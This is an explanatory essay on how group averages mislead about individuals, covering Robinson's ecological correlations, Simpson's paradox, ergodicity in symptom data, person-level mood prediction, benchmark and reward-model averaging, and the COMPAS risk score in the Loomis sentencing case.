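# When Population Averages Are Misapplied to Individuals: Risk Scores, Reward Models and AI Evaluations

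## How an average can be right about a group and wrong about its members

Aggregation error is the use of a statistic that is true of a group, a period or a set of tasks as if it were true of each member. Psychologists and sociologists have warned against versions of it since at least the 1930s. It matters wherever people use data on many cases to decide about one, as when a judge reads a defendant's risk score, a doctor looks up a patient's ten-year chance of a heart attack, or a company buys an AI system because of its test results. The number may be right about the population it came from and still be wrong about the individual case.

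### A forecast that is right on average

Suppose 20% of a population will develop an illness within ten years, and a model predicts a 20% risk for every person. The model is perfectly calibrated, because calibration means that among all cases with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% have the outcome, and likewise for every other risk the model predicts. But since everyone gets the same prediction, a doctor can't use it to tell who will fall ill.

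The model lacks discrimination, the ability to rank people who will have the outcome above people who will not. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who falls ill had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who stays well, counting a tie as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. A model that gives everyone 20% produces only ties, so its AUC is 0.5, no better than ranking people at random.

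Suppose half of a population of 1,000 people smoke, and the risk is 35% for smokers and 5% for non-smokers. That makes 175 plus 25 cases, so the average risk is still 20%. A better model that gives each group its own risk is exactly as well calibrated as the first model, which gives everyone 20%, but its AUC is higher, at 0.73. A check of calibration alone would not distinguish the two models, even though the first overstates a non-smoker's risk fourfold.

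Statisticians call a guarantee marginal if it holds on average over everyone, and conditional if it holds within a stated subgroup or for a stated kind of case. The flat 20% has a marginal guarantee but no conditional guarantee for smokers. Accuracy within a subgroup can be far below the average. A method whose ranges contain the true value 90% of the time overall may be right every time for nine tenths of the cases and never for the remaining tenth.

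Splitting the population once does not settle any one person's risk, because 35% is itself an average over heavy and light smokers, old and young. The problem of deciding which group's frequency to use as a person's probability is called the reference class problem. One modern response, multicalibration, requires predictions to be calibrated in many overlapping groups at once.

### Robinson's census tables

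The best-known demonstration with real people uses data from the 1930 United States census. Robinson's 1950 paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, examined whether foreign birth was associated with illiteracy among 97 million people aged ten and over. About 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born. This gives a correlation of +0.118 among individuals, where 0 means no linear relation and +1 or −1 means a perfect one.

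Then he correlated percentages, as many sociologists of his day did because they lacked data on individuals. The share of foreign-born residents and the share of illiterate residents correlated at −0.526 across the states and at −0.619 across the Census Bureau's nine large divisions. The correlations were negative because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the natives were literate, but anyone with only the percentages would have concluded that immigrants read better than natives.

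Robinson called a correlation between group percentages an ecological correlation ("ecological" here refers to areas, not nature). He warned against inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among group averages, a mistake that Selvin named the ecological fallacy in 1958. The psychologist E. L. Thorndike had published on the same mistake before Robinson, in 1939, as Gelman (2011) notes.

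Robinson used the wrong state-level data, and the right data change his correlation from −0.526 to −0.46. Manfred te Grotenhuis and two co-authors found the error only in 2011. Two years earlier, one of those co-authors, S. V. Subramanian, had described Robinson's calculations as "flawless" in an article by Harvard Medical School. Starmans (2018), in *Expeditie Robinson*, judges that the mistakes don't weaken Robinson's argument. That seems right, because the corrected correlation still has the wrong sign by a wide margin.

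### Why group percentages cannot settle the question

Robinson's explanation starts with a two-by-two table that sorts the people in one area into four cells according to two traits. The area's percentages for each trait depend only on the row and column totals, called the margins. The correlation among individuals depends on the counts in the cells, and many sets of counts fit the same margins.

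His table for New England, from a companion example on race and illiteracy, illustrates this. Of the region's 6,702,000 people aged ten and over, 76,000 (1.1%) were Black and 244,000 (3.6%) were illiterate. Given only those figures, the number of people who were both Black and illiterate could be anywhere from zero to 76,000. The census count was about 4,000, which could not have been worked out from the percentages.

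In the race example, the correlation is positive at every level, but it rises from 0.203 among individuals to 0.773 across states and 0.946 across divisions. The individual correlation is low partly because illiteracy was rare in both groups, even though their rates, 16.3% and 2.7%, differed sixfold. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of a county-level study of infant mortality, includes a more extreme toy example of 16 individuals in four groups, where the group means correlate at 0.998 and the individual values at −0.072.

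Robinson also worked out the exact relation between the correlations. A person's distance from the national average is the sum of two distances, one from the person to the area's average and one from the area's average to the nation's. Variation and covariation split into a between-area part and a within-area part in the same way, as the software guide *Within- and Between-Group Correlation Methods* sets out. From this it follows that

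T = c·d·B + √(1 − c²)·√(1 − d²)·W

T is the total correlation among all individuals, ignoring where they live. B is the ecological correlation, between the areas' percentages, with each area weighted by its population. W is the correlation within areas, that is, between people's deviations from their own area's averages. The letters c and d measure clustering: c² is the share of the variation in the first trait that lies between areas, and d² is the same share for the second trait. In words, the correlation among individuals is a mixture of the correlation between areas and the correlation within them, and clustering sets the weights. Robinson printed the formula solved for the ecological correlation:

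B = (T − √(1 − c²)·√(1 − d²)·W) / (c·d)

If c = 0.3 and d = 0.15, values chosen only for illustration, the between-area correlation has a weight of 0.045 and the within-area correlation a weight of 0.943. With Robinson's values of −0.619 for B and +0.118 for T, W is about 0.155. The strong negative correlation between divisions then contributes just −0.028 to the total, while the modest positive one within them contributes 0.146, so a researcher who sees only B misses the larger contribution.

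Robinson showed that, for a positive correlation, B and T can be equal only if W is at least as large as T. He thought this practically never happened, since people who live in the same area are more alike than people at large. His own immigrant example shows that he overstated this rule. B is negative and T is positive there, so the formula requires W to be larger than T. The exception doesn't justify using ecological correlations for individuals, because B has the wrong sign in that example.

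The formula also explains why correlations grow when small areas are merged into larger ones, as researchers had noticed by 1934. Merging leaves less of the variation between areas, so c and d shrink, which tends to raise B because c·d is its divisor. The within-area correlation also rises a little, which tends to lower B, but Robinson found that the smaller divisor usually has the larger effect. That is why his figures for nine divisions are larger than his figures for the states, even though both describe the same people and traits.

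It takes surprisingly little clustering to produce a large error. Steel, Tranmer and Holt (2006), in *Unravelling Ecological Analysis*, considered a regression with one explanatory variable, where the analyst wants the slope that holds for individuals but has only group means. The slope from the means is a blend of the individual-level slope and the group-level slope. The group-level slope gets the weight

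a = n·δ / (1 + (n − 1)·δ)

where n is the number of people in a group and δ is the correlation between two members of the same group on the explanatory variable. They had census data for Adelaide from 1991, in 1,711 districts of about 450 people aged 15 or over. Having a university degree clustered only weakly by district, with δ at 0.04. By the formula, that is enough to put 95% of the weight on the group-level slope. For sex, which hardly clusters at all (δ was about 0.004), the weight is still above 60%. The districts were small, too; many ecological studies use far larger areas.

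### Reversals and long tails

Simpson's paradox occurs when a trend found in every subgroup reverses or vanishes in the pooled data. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier, 2025) illustrates this with an invented example of two hospitals.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in poor health | 36 of 60 died (60%) | 14 of 20 died (70%) |
| Patients in good health | 4 of 20 died (20%) | 18 of 60 died (30%) |
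| All patients | 40 of 80 died (50%) | 32 of 80 died (40%) |

Hospital A does better than Hospital B with both kinds of patient but worse overall, because three quarters of its patients arrive in poor health and only a quarter of Hospital B's do. If both hospitals had an even mix, the overall rates would be 40% for A and 50% for B. A patient who knows her state of health should choose A, whether it is good or poor.

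Real cases are not rare. Charpentier reproduces the 1973 figures for graduate admissions at Berkeley. Six departments together admitted 44.5% of male applicants and 30.4% of female applicants, but four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had applied in larger numbers to departments that rejected most applicants. He also cites a comparison in which Sweden had a higher overall death rate than Costa Rica (9.29 against 8.12 per thousand) but a lower rate at every age. Half of Costa Rica's inhabitants were under 20.

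The pooled death rate is sometimes a better guide than the finer table. The advice to the patient assumes that people were already in poor or good health when they came in. If Hospital A's own treatment had made its patients sick, comparing patients in the same condition would hide the damage, while the pooled rate would include it. Choosing between the tables requires knowing what caused what, and the counts alone are not enough to determine that.

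An average can mislead even without subgroups or correlations, because the distribution is lopsided. Suppose that on one bus route eight passengers in ten wait 4 minutes and the other two wait 34. The mean wait is 10 minutes, but nobody waits 10 minutes, and 80% of the passengers wait less than half that long. On a second route everybody waits 9 minutes. The second route has the better average, but a random passenger on the first has an 80% chance of a shorter wait than a passenger on the second. A transport authority that wants to cut the total hours lost should go by the mean. Someone deciding which bus to catch may well prefer the first route, depending on how bad a 34-minute wait would be for them.

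### The reply to Robinson: individuals have surroundings

Many researchers concluded from Robinson that they should study individuals and not groups. *Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) used the 1930 census to argue that ignoring groups is also a mistake. It fitted a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of personal traits and of places at the same time. The model predicted the log odds of being illiterate from race and nativity, as traits of persons, and from laws imposing segregated schooling (Jim Crow laws), as a trait of states.

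Illiteracy varied widely between states, and their racial and immigrant make-up could not account for the variation. When the model allowed for differences between states, the association between a person's race or nativity and illiteracy weakened considerably. States with Jim Crow education laws had more illiteracy among both Black and white residents, and the association with these laws was strongest for Black residents. So a correlation computed over individuals alone, such as Robinson's 0.203, partly reflects differences between the states they lived in. Subramanian and colleagues call attributing all of it to a person's race the individualistic fallacy.

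The segregating states differed from the others in many ways besides their school laws, including poverty, and a single year's census cannot fully separate the effect of the laws from the effects of those other differences. In *Response*, their 2009 reply to commentators, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues point out that one critic, Oakes, reran the analysis with further socio-economic data on individuals and got the same result. That helps, but it still doesn't show what the laws did by themselves.

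The general point does not depend on the size of that effect. Harvard Medical School retells an example from Glenn Firebaugh, another commentator, about George Wallace, the segregationist candidate in the 1968 presidential election. Wallace won a larger share of the vote in regions with more Black residents, although surveys showed that Black voters were less likely to support him. White voters must have been more likely to back him where more of their neighbours were Black. An analyst with only regional totals could wrongly conclude that Black voters favoured Wallace. Individual records of race and vote would correct that mistake, but without each voter's region, the analyst would miss how the racial makeup of an area affected white voters' support.

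An ecological correlation still cannot stand in for an individual one, but individual records alone are not enough to avoid the error. A person's risk can depend as much on the hospital, school or police district as on anything in the person's own file, and a model that lacks that information averages over those differences with no sign of this in its output.

### Telling it apart from noise and from a bad sample

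Aggregation error is easy to confuse with two more familiar problems, noise and sampling bias. Noise is random variation from small samples and imperfect measurement, and it shrinks as more data are collected. Sampling bias occurs when the sample doesn't resemble the population, as when a telephone poll reaches mostly retired people. The sample's average is then wrong about the group itself, but better sampling or reweighting can correct it.

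Neither remedy reduces aggregation error. Robinson used the census, not a sample, and a perfect count of every state would still have left the ecological correlation negative and the individual one positive. More data would only have made readers more confident in the wrong conclusion. As Steel and colleagues explain, the error comes from how people end up in their groups. If people were assigned to groups at random, group averages would give unbiased estimates of individual-level means, correlations and slopes. Those estimates would be noisy, but more groups would make them more precise. Robinson's data did not meet this condition because immigrants did not settle at random.

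An average is a poor guide to a group's members when there are real differences between them, as opposed to measurement noise. These differences, called heterogeneity, can be very hard to see. If 20 of 100 patients fall ill, each may have had a 20% risk, or 20 may have been certain to fall ill while the other 80 were safe. The outcomes alone can't distinguish these two cases, because the total is the same in both and each patient falls ill once or not at all. Telling them apart requires further evidence, such as a trait that predicts who falls ill or repeated observations of the same person.

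### Averages over people, tasks and time

Robinson's percentages average over people, and most risk scores are produced the same way. A risk score is a number that estimates one person's chance of some event, such as a new arrest or a stroke, from what happened to earlier people with similar records. Courts and clinics use these scores to help make decisions about that person.

Developers of AI systems also average over people, but less visibly. They train a reward model to score an AI system's responses, using human judgements of which of two responses is better, and then use the scores to train the system. The judgements usually come from many people, but the standard method treats them as if one person had made them all.

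AI evaluations mostly average over tasks instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for marking the answers. Its headline figure is usually the share of items that a system gets right. A system could score 70% because it has a 70% chance of solving each item, or because it always solves seven items in ten and always fails the other three. Retrying after a failure helps only with the first kind of system, and the second is a poor choice for a user whose daily work resembles the items it fails.

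The same ambiguity arises when people change over time. If 70% of the people in a survey are in a good mood today, everyone may be in a good mood on seven days in ten, or seven people in ten may always be in a good mood and the other three never. MATILDA's *Ecological fallacy*, a page on a Utrecht University methods site, classifies inferring what happens within a person from results about a population as an ecological fallacy, or "generalization slip". The inference is sound only if the process is ergodic, meaning that the statistics across people at one time equal the statistics of one person over time. Testing whether human moods come close to meeting that condition requires measuring the same people many times.

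## Mood and symptoms: groups compared with the same people over time

Fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones, because practice makes people both quicker and more accurate. But any one typist makes more errors when typing faster than usual. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) uses this example from the psychologist Ellen Hamaker to explain why a relation across people need not hold within a person.

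Suppose a beginner usually types 40 words a minute and makes 18 errors per thousand words, while an expert types 80 words a minute and makes 6. Each makes 5 more errors per thousand words when typing 10 words a minute faster than usual. Each extra word per minute therefore goes with 0.3 fewer errors per thousand words when we compare the two people, but 0.5 more when either one speeds up. An employer who saw only the comparison between people and told staff to type faster would get more errors.

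If typing were an ergodic process, its statistics would be the same across people as within one person, and the two relations would have to agree. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* (Zuidersma, Riese and colleagues, 2020) explains that an ergodic process must be homogeneous and stationary. It is homogeneous if everyone has the same averages, variances and correlations, including the correlations between successive measurements, and stationary if none of these change over time. Typing isn't homogeneous, because experts and beginners differ in average speed, and it isn't stationary while the beginner is still improving.

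### The same ratings read in two directions

Fisher and colleagues looked for ergodicity in six existing datasets from the United States and the Netherlands, each with many measurements per person. In one, 43 people with depression or an anxiety disorder and 35 healthy volunteers rated their symptoms from 0 to 100 on their phones four times a day for 30 days, giving about 130 ratings each. Four other datasets recorded positive and negative moods, and the sixth recorded heart rhythms.

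The ratings can be laid out as a grid with a column for each person and a row for each occasion. Each row is a snapshot of 78 people, like an ordinary survey, and each column is one person's history. The researchers calculated the same correlation down every column and along 78 randomly chosen rows, so both sets come from the same people. The table gives the mean of each set, with its standard deviation in brackets.

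| Pair of measures | Across people | Within people |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and anhedonia (loss of interest or pleasure) | 0.75 (0.07) | 0.47 (0.23) |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 (0.08) | 0.40 (0.22) |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 (0.11) | 0.23 (0.23) |
| Positive and negative mood, patients with personality disorders | 0.01 (0.09) | 0.05 (0.23) |
| Positive and negative mood, mindfulness trial | −0.50 (0.09) | −0.58 (0.21) |

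For depression and anxiety symptoms, the correlation across people is much stronger than the typical correlation within a person. For positive and negative mood, the two correlations are often close. Fisher and colleagues count the two as agreeing in four of nine comparisons, but individuals differ widely in all nine. For example, the correlation between depressed mood and worry ranged from −0.11 in one person to 0.89 in another.

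Robinson's formula, applied to people instead of areas, helps to explain the gap between 0.75 and 0.47. A snapshot mixes lasting differences between people, some of whom are usually both low and uninterested, with momentary ups and downs, while one person's history contains only the ups and downs. If, for illustration, 60% of the variation in both symptoms lay between people, a correlation of 0.94 between their usual levels and 0.47 within each person would produce 0.75 in the snapshot. This dataset combined patients with healthy volunteers, so usual levels probably differed widely. Some of the gap may also come from measurement noise, which makes up a larger share of the variation within one person than across everybody.

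The differences could matter for treatment. In exposure therapy, patients face what they fear, on the assumption that avoiding it less will reduce their fear over time. In some participants, fear and avoidance did not rise and fall together at all. That doesn't show that exposure would fail for them, but no one could tell from the group correlation of 0.46 that such people exist.

### Which of the numbers carry weight

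Fisher and colleagues also report that standard deviations were on average 7.85 times larger for individuals than for groups. For depressed mood, the standard deviation was 22.01 points for individuals and 2.77 points for groups. Most of this difference comes from averaging rather than from a failure of group data.

The 2.77 is the spread of the row averages, each taken over 78 people. When unrelated ratings are averaged, highs and lows cancel, and the spread shrinks by a factor of the square root of the number of ratings. Dividing 22.01 by √78 gives about 2.5, close to 2.77. In the dataset with 83 people, √83 is 9.1, and the reported ratios are 9.25 and 9.14. The match is looser in the other datasets, but the ratio still depends on sample size. With 7,800 people instead of 78, it would have been about ten times larger without any difference in people's moods.

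The paper doesn't make clear what the 22.01 measures. If it is the typical spread of one person's ratings, an ergodic process would give a similar ratio. If it is the spread of the 78 personal averages, it reveals a departure from ergodicity, but only the familiar one that some people are usually more depressed than others. The agreement between group and individual means, which held for 14 of 15 measures, isn't informative either, because in a complete grid the average of the row averages always equals the average of the column averages.

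The spread of the within-person correlations is much better evidence, because it can be compared with the spread expected by chance. If everyone's true correlation were 0.47, estimates from 130 independent ratings would have a standard deviation of about 0.07. The reported standard deviation is 0.23, more than three times as large. Successive ratings are not independent, so chance would produce a spread larger than 0.07, but the standard deviation was still 0.22 after the researchers removed the dependence on earlier ratings. People therefore do seem to differ in how closely the two symptoms are correlated.

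The snapshot correlations, by contrast, vary little more than chance predicts. For a correlation of 0.75 among 78 people, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the reported figure is 0.07. This undercuts one of the paper's starker warnings, that only 68% of individual correlations fall within a range that group data would predict to cover 99.7%. That range shows how precisely a survey of 78 people estimates the correlation across the group. It doesn't predict the correlations within individuals, and it would get narrower as more people were surveyed.

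### What can be inferred without ergodicity

Fisher and colleagues write that group findings generalise to individuals only if the process is ergodic. In a 2019 reply, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried object to the word "only". They describe a continuum between ergodic and non-ergodic processes, along which group and individual results can partly agree.

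Their main idea, conditional equivalence, is that the two levels agree once the analysis controls for the ways people differ or change. In the typing example, a researcher could compare typists who have the same usual speed. Among them, those who happen to be hurrying make 0.5 more errors for each extra word per minute, the same increase that holds within each person. The researcher can therefore recover the within-person relation from a single snapshot, even though typing is not ergodic.

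This works because hurrying worsens both typists' work by the same amount. If it affected some people more than others, the researcher would need to know why, as well as everyone's usual speed. Symptoms appear to pose this harder problem. For example, people with mood disorders have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol on average, but Zuidersma and colleagues cite a study that followed 30 people separately and found that the relationship between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person.

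Randomisation is another way to reach conditional equivalence. If chance decides who gets a drug and who gets a placebo, the two groups will be alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured. The difference in their outcomes then estimates the effect on the average person, as Adolf and Fried put it, provided the effect is stable over time. The effect on a particular patient may differ. For example, a drug that lowers a symptom score by 5 points in 70% of patients and raises it by 5 points in the rest has an average benefit of 2 points.

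An n-of-1 trial can test whether a drug helps one patient by alternating drug and placebo in random order and comparing the periods. It requires repeated measurements and a treatment that acts and wears off fairly quickly. Many questions don't require such a trial. Zuidersma and colleagues give the example of a lettuce farmer, who cares about the yield of the whole field and can ignore individual plants. A health service choosing which drug to fund is partly in the farmer's position, but a patient deciding whether to keep taking the drug needs to know how it affects them.

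### Reversed signs in brain activity

The correlations between depression symptoms were weaker within people than across them, but usually had the same sign. Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonergodicity and Simpson’s paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, found relations that changed sign, as in the typing example. They used brain scans of 4,423 children doing a stop-signal task. The children pressed a button to show which way an arrow pointed, but had to hold back if a stop signal appeared, which happened on 60 of 360 trials. A successful stop leaves no response to time, so the researchers used a computational model of behaviour to estimate each child's stopping time on each stop trial.

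Children who stopped faster on average had more activity in many brain regions during successful stops. But within each child, several of those regions tended to be more active when stopping was slower. In five of the 14 brain networks examined, the associations between children and within children were both statistically significant and had opposite signs. The pattern within children fits the explanation that difficult trials require more activity, although the comparison between children might suggest that more activity in these networks speeds up stopping.

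Stopping time is estimated with a model, so the reversal could in principle come from the model. But ordinary reaction times, which the researchers measured directly, also had opposite associations with activity in several brain areas at the two levels. The associations are weak at both levels, with many correlations between children below 0.1. They describe tendencies in a large sample and would be little use for predicting one child's performance.

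Studying people over time did not remove the problem of averaging either. The model divided the children into 2,487 who became less prepared for a stop signal as more ordinary trials went by, and 1,936 who became more prepared. In half the networks, slower stopping was associated with more activity in one group and less in the other. In the anterior salience network, which helps to detect important events, the association in the full sample came entirely from the larger group, where it was twice as strong. The smaller group showed no significant effect.

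### Predicting mood by identifying the person

Developers of mental health apps hope to predict a user's mood from phone and watch data, so the app can offer help at the right moment. They often pool the records of many people, train a model on them and report R², the share of the variation in mood that the model explains. Perfect prediction gives an R² of 1, always guessing the overall average gives 0, and predictions less accurate than that guess give a negative number.

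A model with a high R² in pooled data can be useless for predicting how one person's mood changes from day to day. Suppose half of an app's users average 3 out of 10 for mood and the other half average 7, and each person's daily ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The total variance is 5, with 4 from differences between people and 1 from changes within each person. A model that always predicts each user's own average has an R² of 0.8, but it makes the same prediction on that user's best and worst days.

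DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, showed that this happens with real data. For some mood measures, guessing each person's own average explained over 80% of the variance. They proposed judging models by "user lift", the reduction in error compared with that guess. They tried to predict stress and happiness from phone location in two public datasets, with 15 and 31 usable participants. Guessing each day that a student was in their most common state, stressed or not stressed, was wrong 29.19% of the time, and the best model was wrong 29.09% of the time. None of their six models did significantly better than the personal guess, and four did worse. About 77% of the studies they reviewed had not reported a personal baseline, so readers could not tell whether those models had any lift.

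A model can use personal averages without knowing names, because a person's habits can identify them. Whether a test exposes this depends on how researchers divide the data. They train the model on one part and test it on the rest. If they split the data by record, the same person appears in both parts. If they split it by person, everyone in the test is new. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate the difference with four imaginary people whose walking speeds never change. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2.

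When each person has ten records and the data are split by record, the model can learn that a speed of 0.4 belongs to a healthy person, and it classifies everyone correctly. When the data are split by person, its training data don't include the speed of 0.4, and it classifies the slow healthy person as a patient and the faster patient as healthy. Its accuracy falls to 50%. Saeb and colleagues trained a model on real data from phones carried by up to 30 people to distinguish activities such as sitting and climbing stairs. When they split the data by record, the error was about 2% however many people they included. When they split by person, it was 27% with two people and fell to between 7% and 9% with 30. Almost half of the clinical studies in their review had split by record.

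Prediction accuracy fell more steeply in a recent study of students' moods. In *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*, Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues (2026) followed 24 students for up to a year, collecting one set of ratings a day and continuous phone data on movement, travel and phone use. Their pooled model, which did not include the students' identities, had an R² between 0.14 for sadness and 0.38 for happiness when they split the data by record. When they split by person, the same kind of model scored between −0.11 and 0.01. The pooled model's predictions had reflected which students tend to be happy, and almost nothing that carried over to a new student. A model given only each student's ID number scored between 0.17 and 0.50. Adding all the behavioural data to the ID number made almost no difference, with scores between 0.18 and 0.49.

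In Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, Little argues that splitting by person can reveal a model's reliance on identity but can't correct it, and that it misses other false cues. If all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than all the patients, a model can pass the test by detecting age. Little also warns that leaving out a whole person can remove part of the pattern the model needs, which makes the model look worse than it is. Varoquaux adds that a tool meant to forecast the future state of people it already has data on should be tested on each person's later records, held out from training. That split is right for many mood apps, but it lets the model use what it has learned about each person's usual mood, so its accuracy has to be compared with that of predicting each person's average.

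### Testing against the personal average

The two datasets that DeMasi and colleagues used did not come from psychiatric patients. Patients' moods might vary more, which would leave more for a model to predict. *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* (Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports on 242 outpatients in Berlin with depression, anxiety and related disorders. They rated their negative mood from 1 to 7, eight times a day for two weeks, while a watch and a phone recorded heart rate, steps and location. This produced 19,792 ratings with matching sensor data.

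The researchers set aside 24 patients as new users. For the other 218, they trained models on the first 80% of each person's data and tested them on the last 20%. The table shows the average error in points on the 1-to-7 scale. A random forest is a standard machine learning method that averages many decision trees.

| Method of prediction | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Average over everyone | 0.943 | 0.874 |
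| Pooled random forest, sensor and context data | 0.932 | 0.867 |
| The same, plus age, medication and other background facts | 0.846 | 0.931 |
| The person's own average | 0.600 | 0.682 |
| Random forest with a personal adjustment | 0.596 | 0.857 |

Without information about the person, the pooled forest explained only about 1% of the variance from the sensor data. Adding background facts seemed to improve predictions for known patients but made them worse for new ones, which suggests that the model had used those facts to tell patients apart. Using each person's own average cut the error by more than a third. The best model, which combined a pooled forest with an adjustment for each person, improved on that average by only 0.004 points.

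Hammelrath and colleagues conclude that personalised models substantially outperform population-based ones, and the table supports this. But they acknowledge that the advantage may come from each person's usual level of mood rather than from tracking changes. Such an advantage is almost no help in deciding when an app should step in, because a person's average is the same at every hour and can't show which hours are bad.

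*Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* (Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. The study built a separate model for each of 11 patients with recurrent depression, using up to a year of daily ratings. Each model was trained on at least 60 days and predicted the following weeks. Linear models did significantly better than the patient's own average in 8 of the 11 patients, and random forests did so in a slightly different 8. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 43% to 90%. The linear models' gains ranged from 0.05 to 1.23 points on a 20-point scale.

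The researchers had planned to require an R² of at least 0.30 and an average error below one point. No patient's model met both requirements, so they instead tested whether each model improved on the baseline at all. That baseline, the patient's earlier average, was also fixed during each test period. The largest gain came from a patient for whom the earlier average had become a very poor guide, and the models had access to the date as well as the sensor data. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect slow drifts in mood, which an average of recent ratings might also have caught. Even so, the study gives reason to think that phone and watch data can help track daily changes in some patients, given months of data on each. *Development of personalized machine learning models for predicting panic attacks* reports that, among 39 students wearing a sensor ring, personalised models forecast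 the coming week's risk slightly better than chance, while a pooled model did not.

Models of single people need a lot of data. When Phanord and colleagues trained a separate model for each student, the average R² across test sets was negative for all five ratings, meaning that the models did worse than a constant guess. A new user has no history, so the population average is a sensible first prediction. As ratings come in, the prediction should shift toward the person's own average, and it should shift faster when people differ more from each other and vary less themselves. In the invented app whose users have moods around 3 or 7, the between-person variance is 4 and the within-person variance is 1. The best weighted average of the population's mean and the user's own would give the user's own a weight of 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, after one day and 4/(4 + 1/7), or about 97%, after a week.

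## COMPAS and the Loomis case: a group score in an individual sentence

A judge has to sentence a defendant before knowing whether they will reoffend, so any estimate of that risk has to draw largely on what happened to other people. A mood app, by contrast, can start from the population average and move towards a user's own average as ratings come in. The best-known American ruling on whether a court may use such a risk estimate is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

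### The score and the sentence

Wisconsin charged Loomis with five offences after a drive-by shooting and alleged that he had driven the car. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that Northpointe designed to help corrections staff place, supervise and treat offenders. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview to score the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each on a scale from one to ten. Loomis scored as high risk on all three. His report also listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while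 on parole. Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how these answers had produced the scores.

The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis's two sentences totaled six years in prison and five years of supervision after release.

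Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he couldn't check the score's accuracy, that it improperly took gender into account, and that its use of group data denied him an individualised sentence. Nobody disputed that the score relied on group data. The Wisconsin Supreme Court explained that COMPAS compares information about an offender with a similar group, and does not predict that person's specific likelihood of reoffending. The state's corrections department gave an example of how this can mislead. A young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision will score medium or high for violence even without ever having committed a violent offence.

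The justices upheld the sentence without dissent. They accepted that letting a score determine the sentence would raise a constitutional problem, but thought that weighing it alongside other evidence gave the judge more complete information about the defendant. They expected judges to disagree with the score where appropriate, as the corrections department expects its own staff to do in about 10% of cases. The sentencing judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, so we can learn little from the case about what happens when a judge depends on the score.

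### What the warnings can change

The ruling put limits on later judges. They may not use risk scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any background report that includes COMPAS has to carry these limits and five warnings:

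- Northpointe's trade secrecy prevents disclosure of how COMPAS weighs its factors.
- The scores come from group data and can identify groups of high-risk offenders, "not a particular high-risk individual".
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population.
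- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The warning about group data can keep a judge from reading "high risk" as a finding about Loomis himself, like a positive blood test, when it describes people with similar records. But the warning applies equally to every COMPAS score, so it gives a judge no reason to trust one defendant's score less than another's, and it doesn't provide a better estimate. Judges also don't see a probability they could adjust, because an eight on the ten-point scale doesn't mean an 80% chance of reoffending.

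*State v. Loomis*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicts that the warnings will have little effect. The warnings don't indicate how strong the criticisms of COMPAS are, and judges have no way to work out how far to discount a score whose method is secret. Judges may also be prone to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen, even a poor one. A judge who sees an unexpectedly high score might lengthen a sentence without noticing its influence. The comment cites no study of judges who had read the warnings, but this inference from general psychology is plausible.

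The duty to give independent reasons is stronger, since an appeal court can check whether a judge has given them. But the judge writes them after seeing the score, and a long criminal record could support several different sentences. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, though a transcript will often not show which a judge did.

The court's limits on COMPAS also conflict. Judges may use it to divert low-risk offenders from prison, but not to decide who is incarcerated. If two people are both heading for prison and a judge diverts one because of a low score, the score has determined which of them is incarcerated.

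### Can group data support any estimate for one person?

The court's warning is less radical than the claim Hart, Michie and Cooke made in the *British Journal of Psychiatry* in 2007, that group data are useless for judging an individual. If they were right, courts should exclude such scores altogether, since no warning could make them informative.

Hart and his co-authors examined the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, an older tool than COMPAS that sorts violent offenders into nine categories. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) reproduces the data. Of 618 offenders, 192 committed further violence. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 did, or 35%. Hart and his co-authors calculated a 95% confidence interval for this figure, meaning a range from a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. The range was 27% to 44% for the group and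 3% to 91% for an individual in it. The individual ranges were about this wide in every category, and Hart and his co-authors concluded that the results were "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

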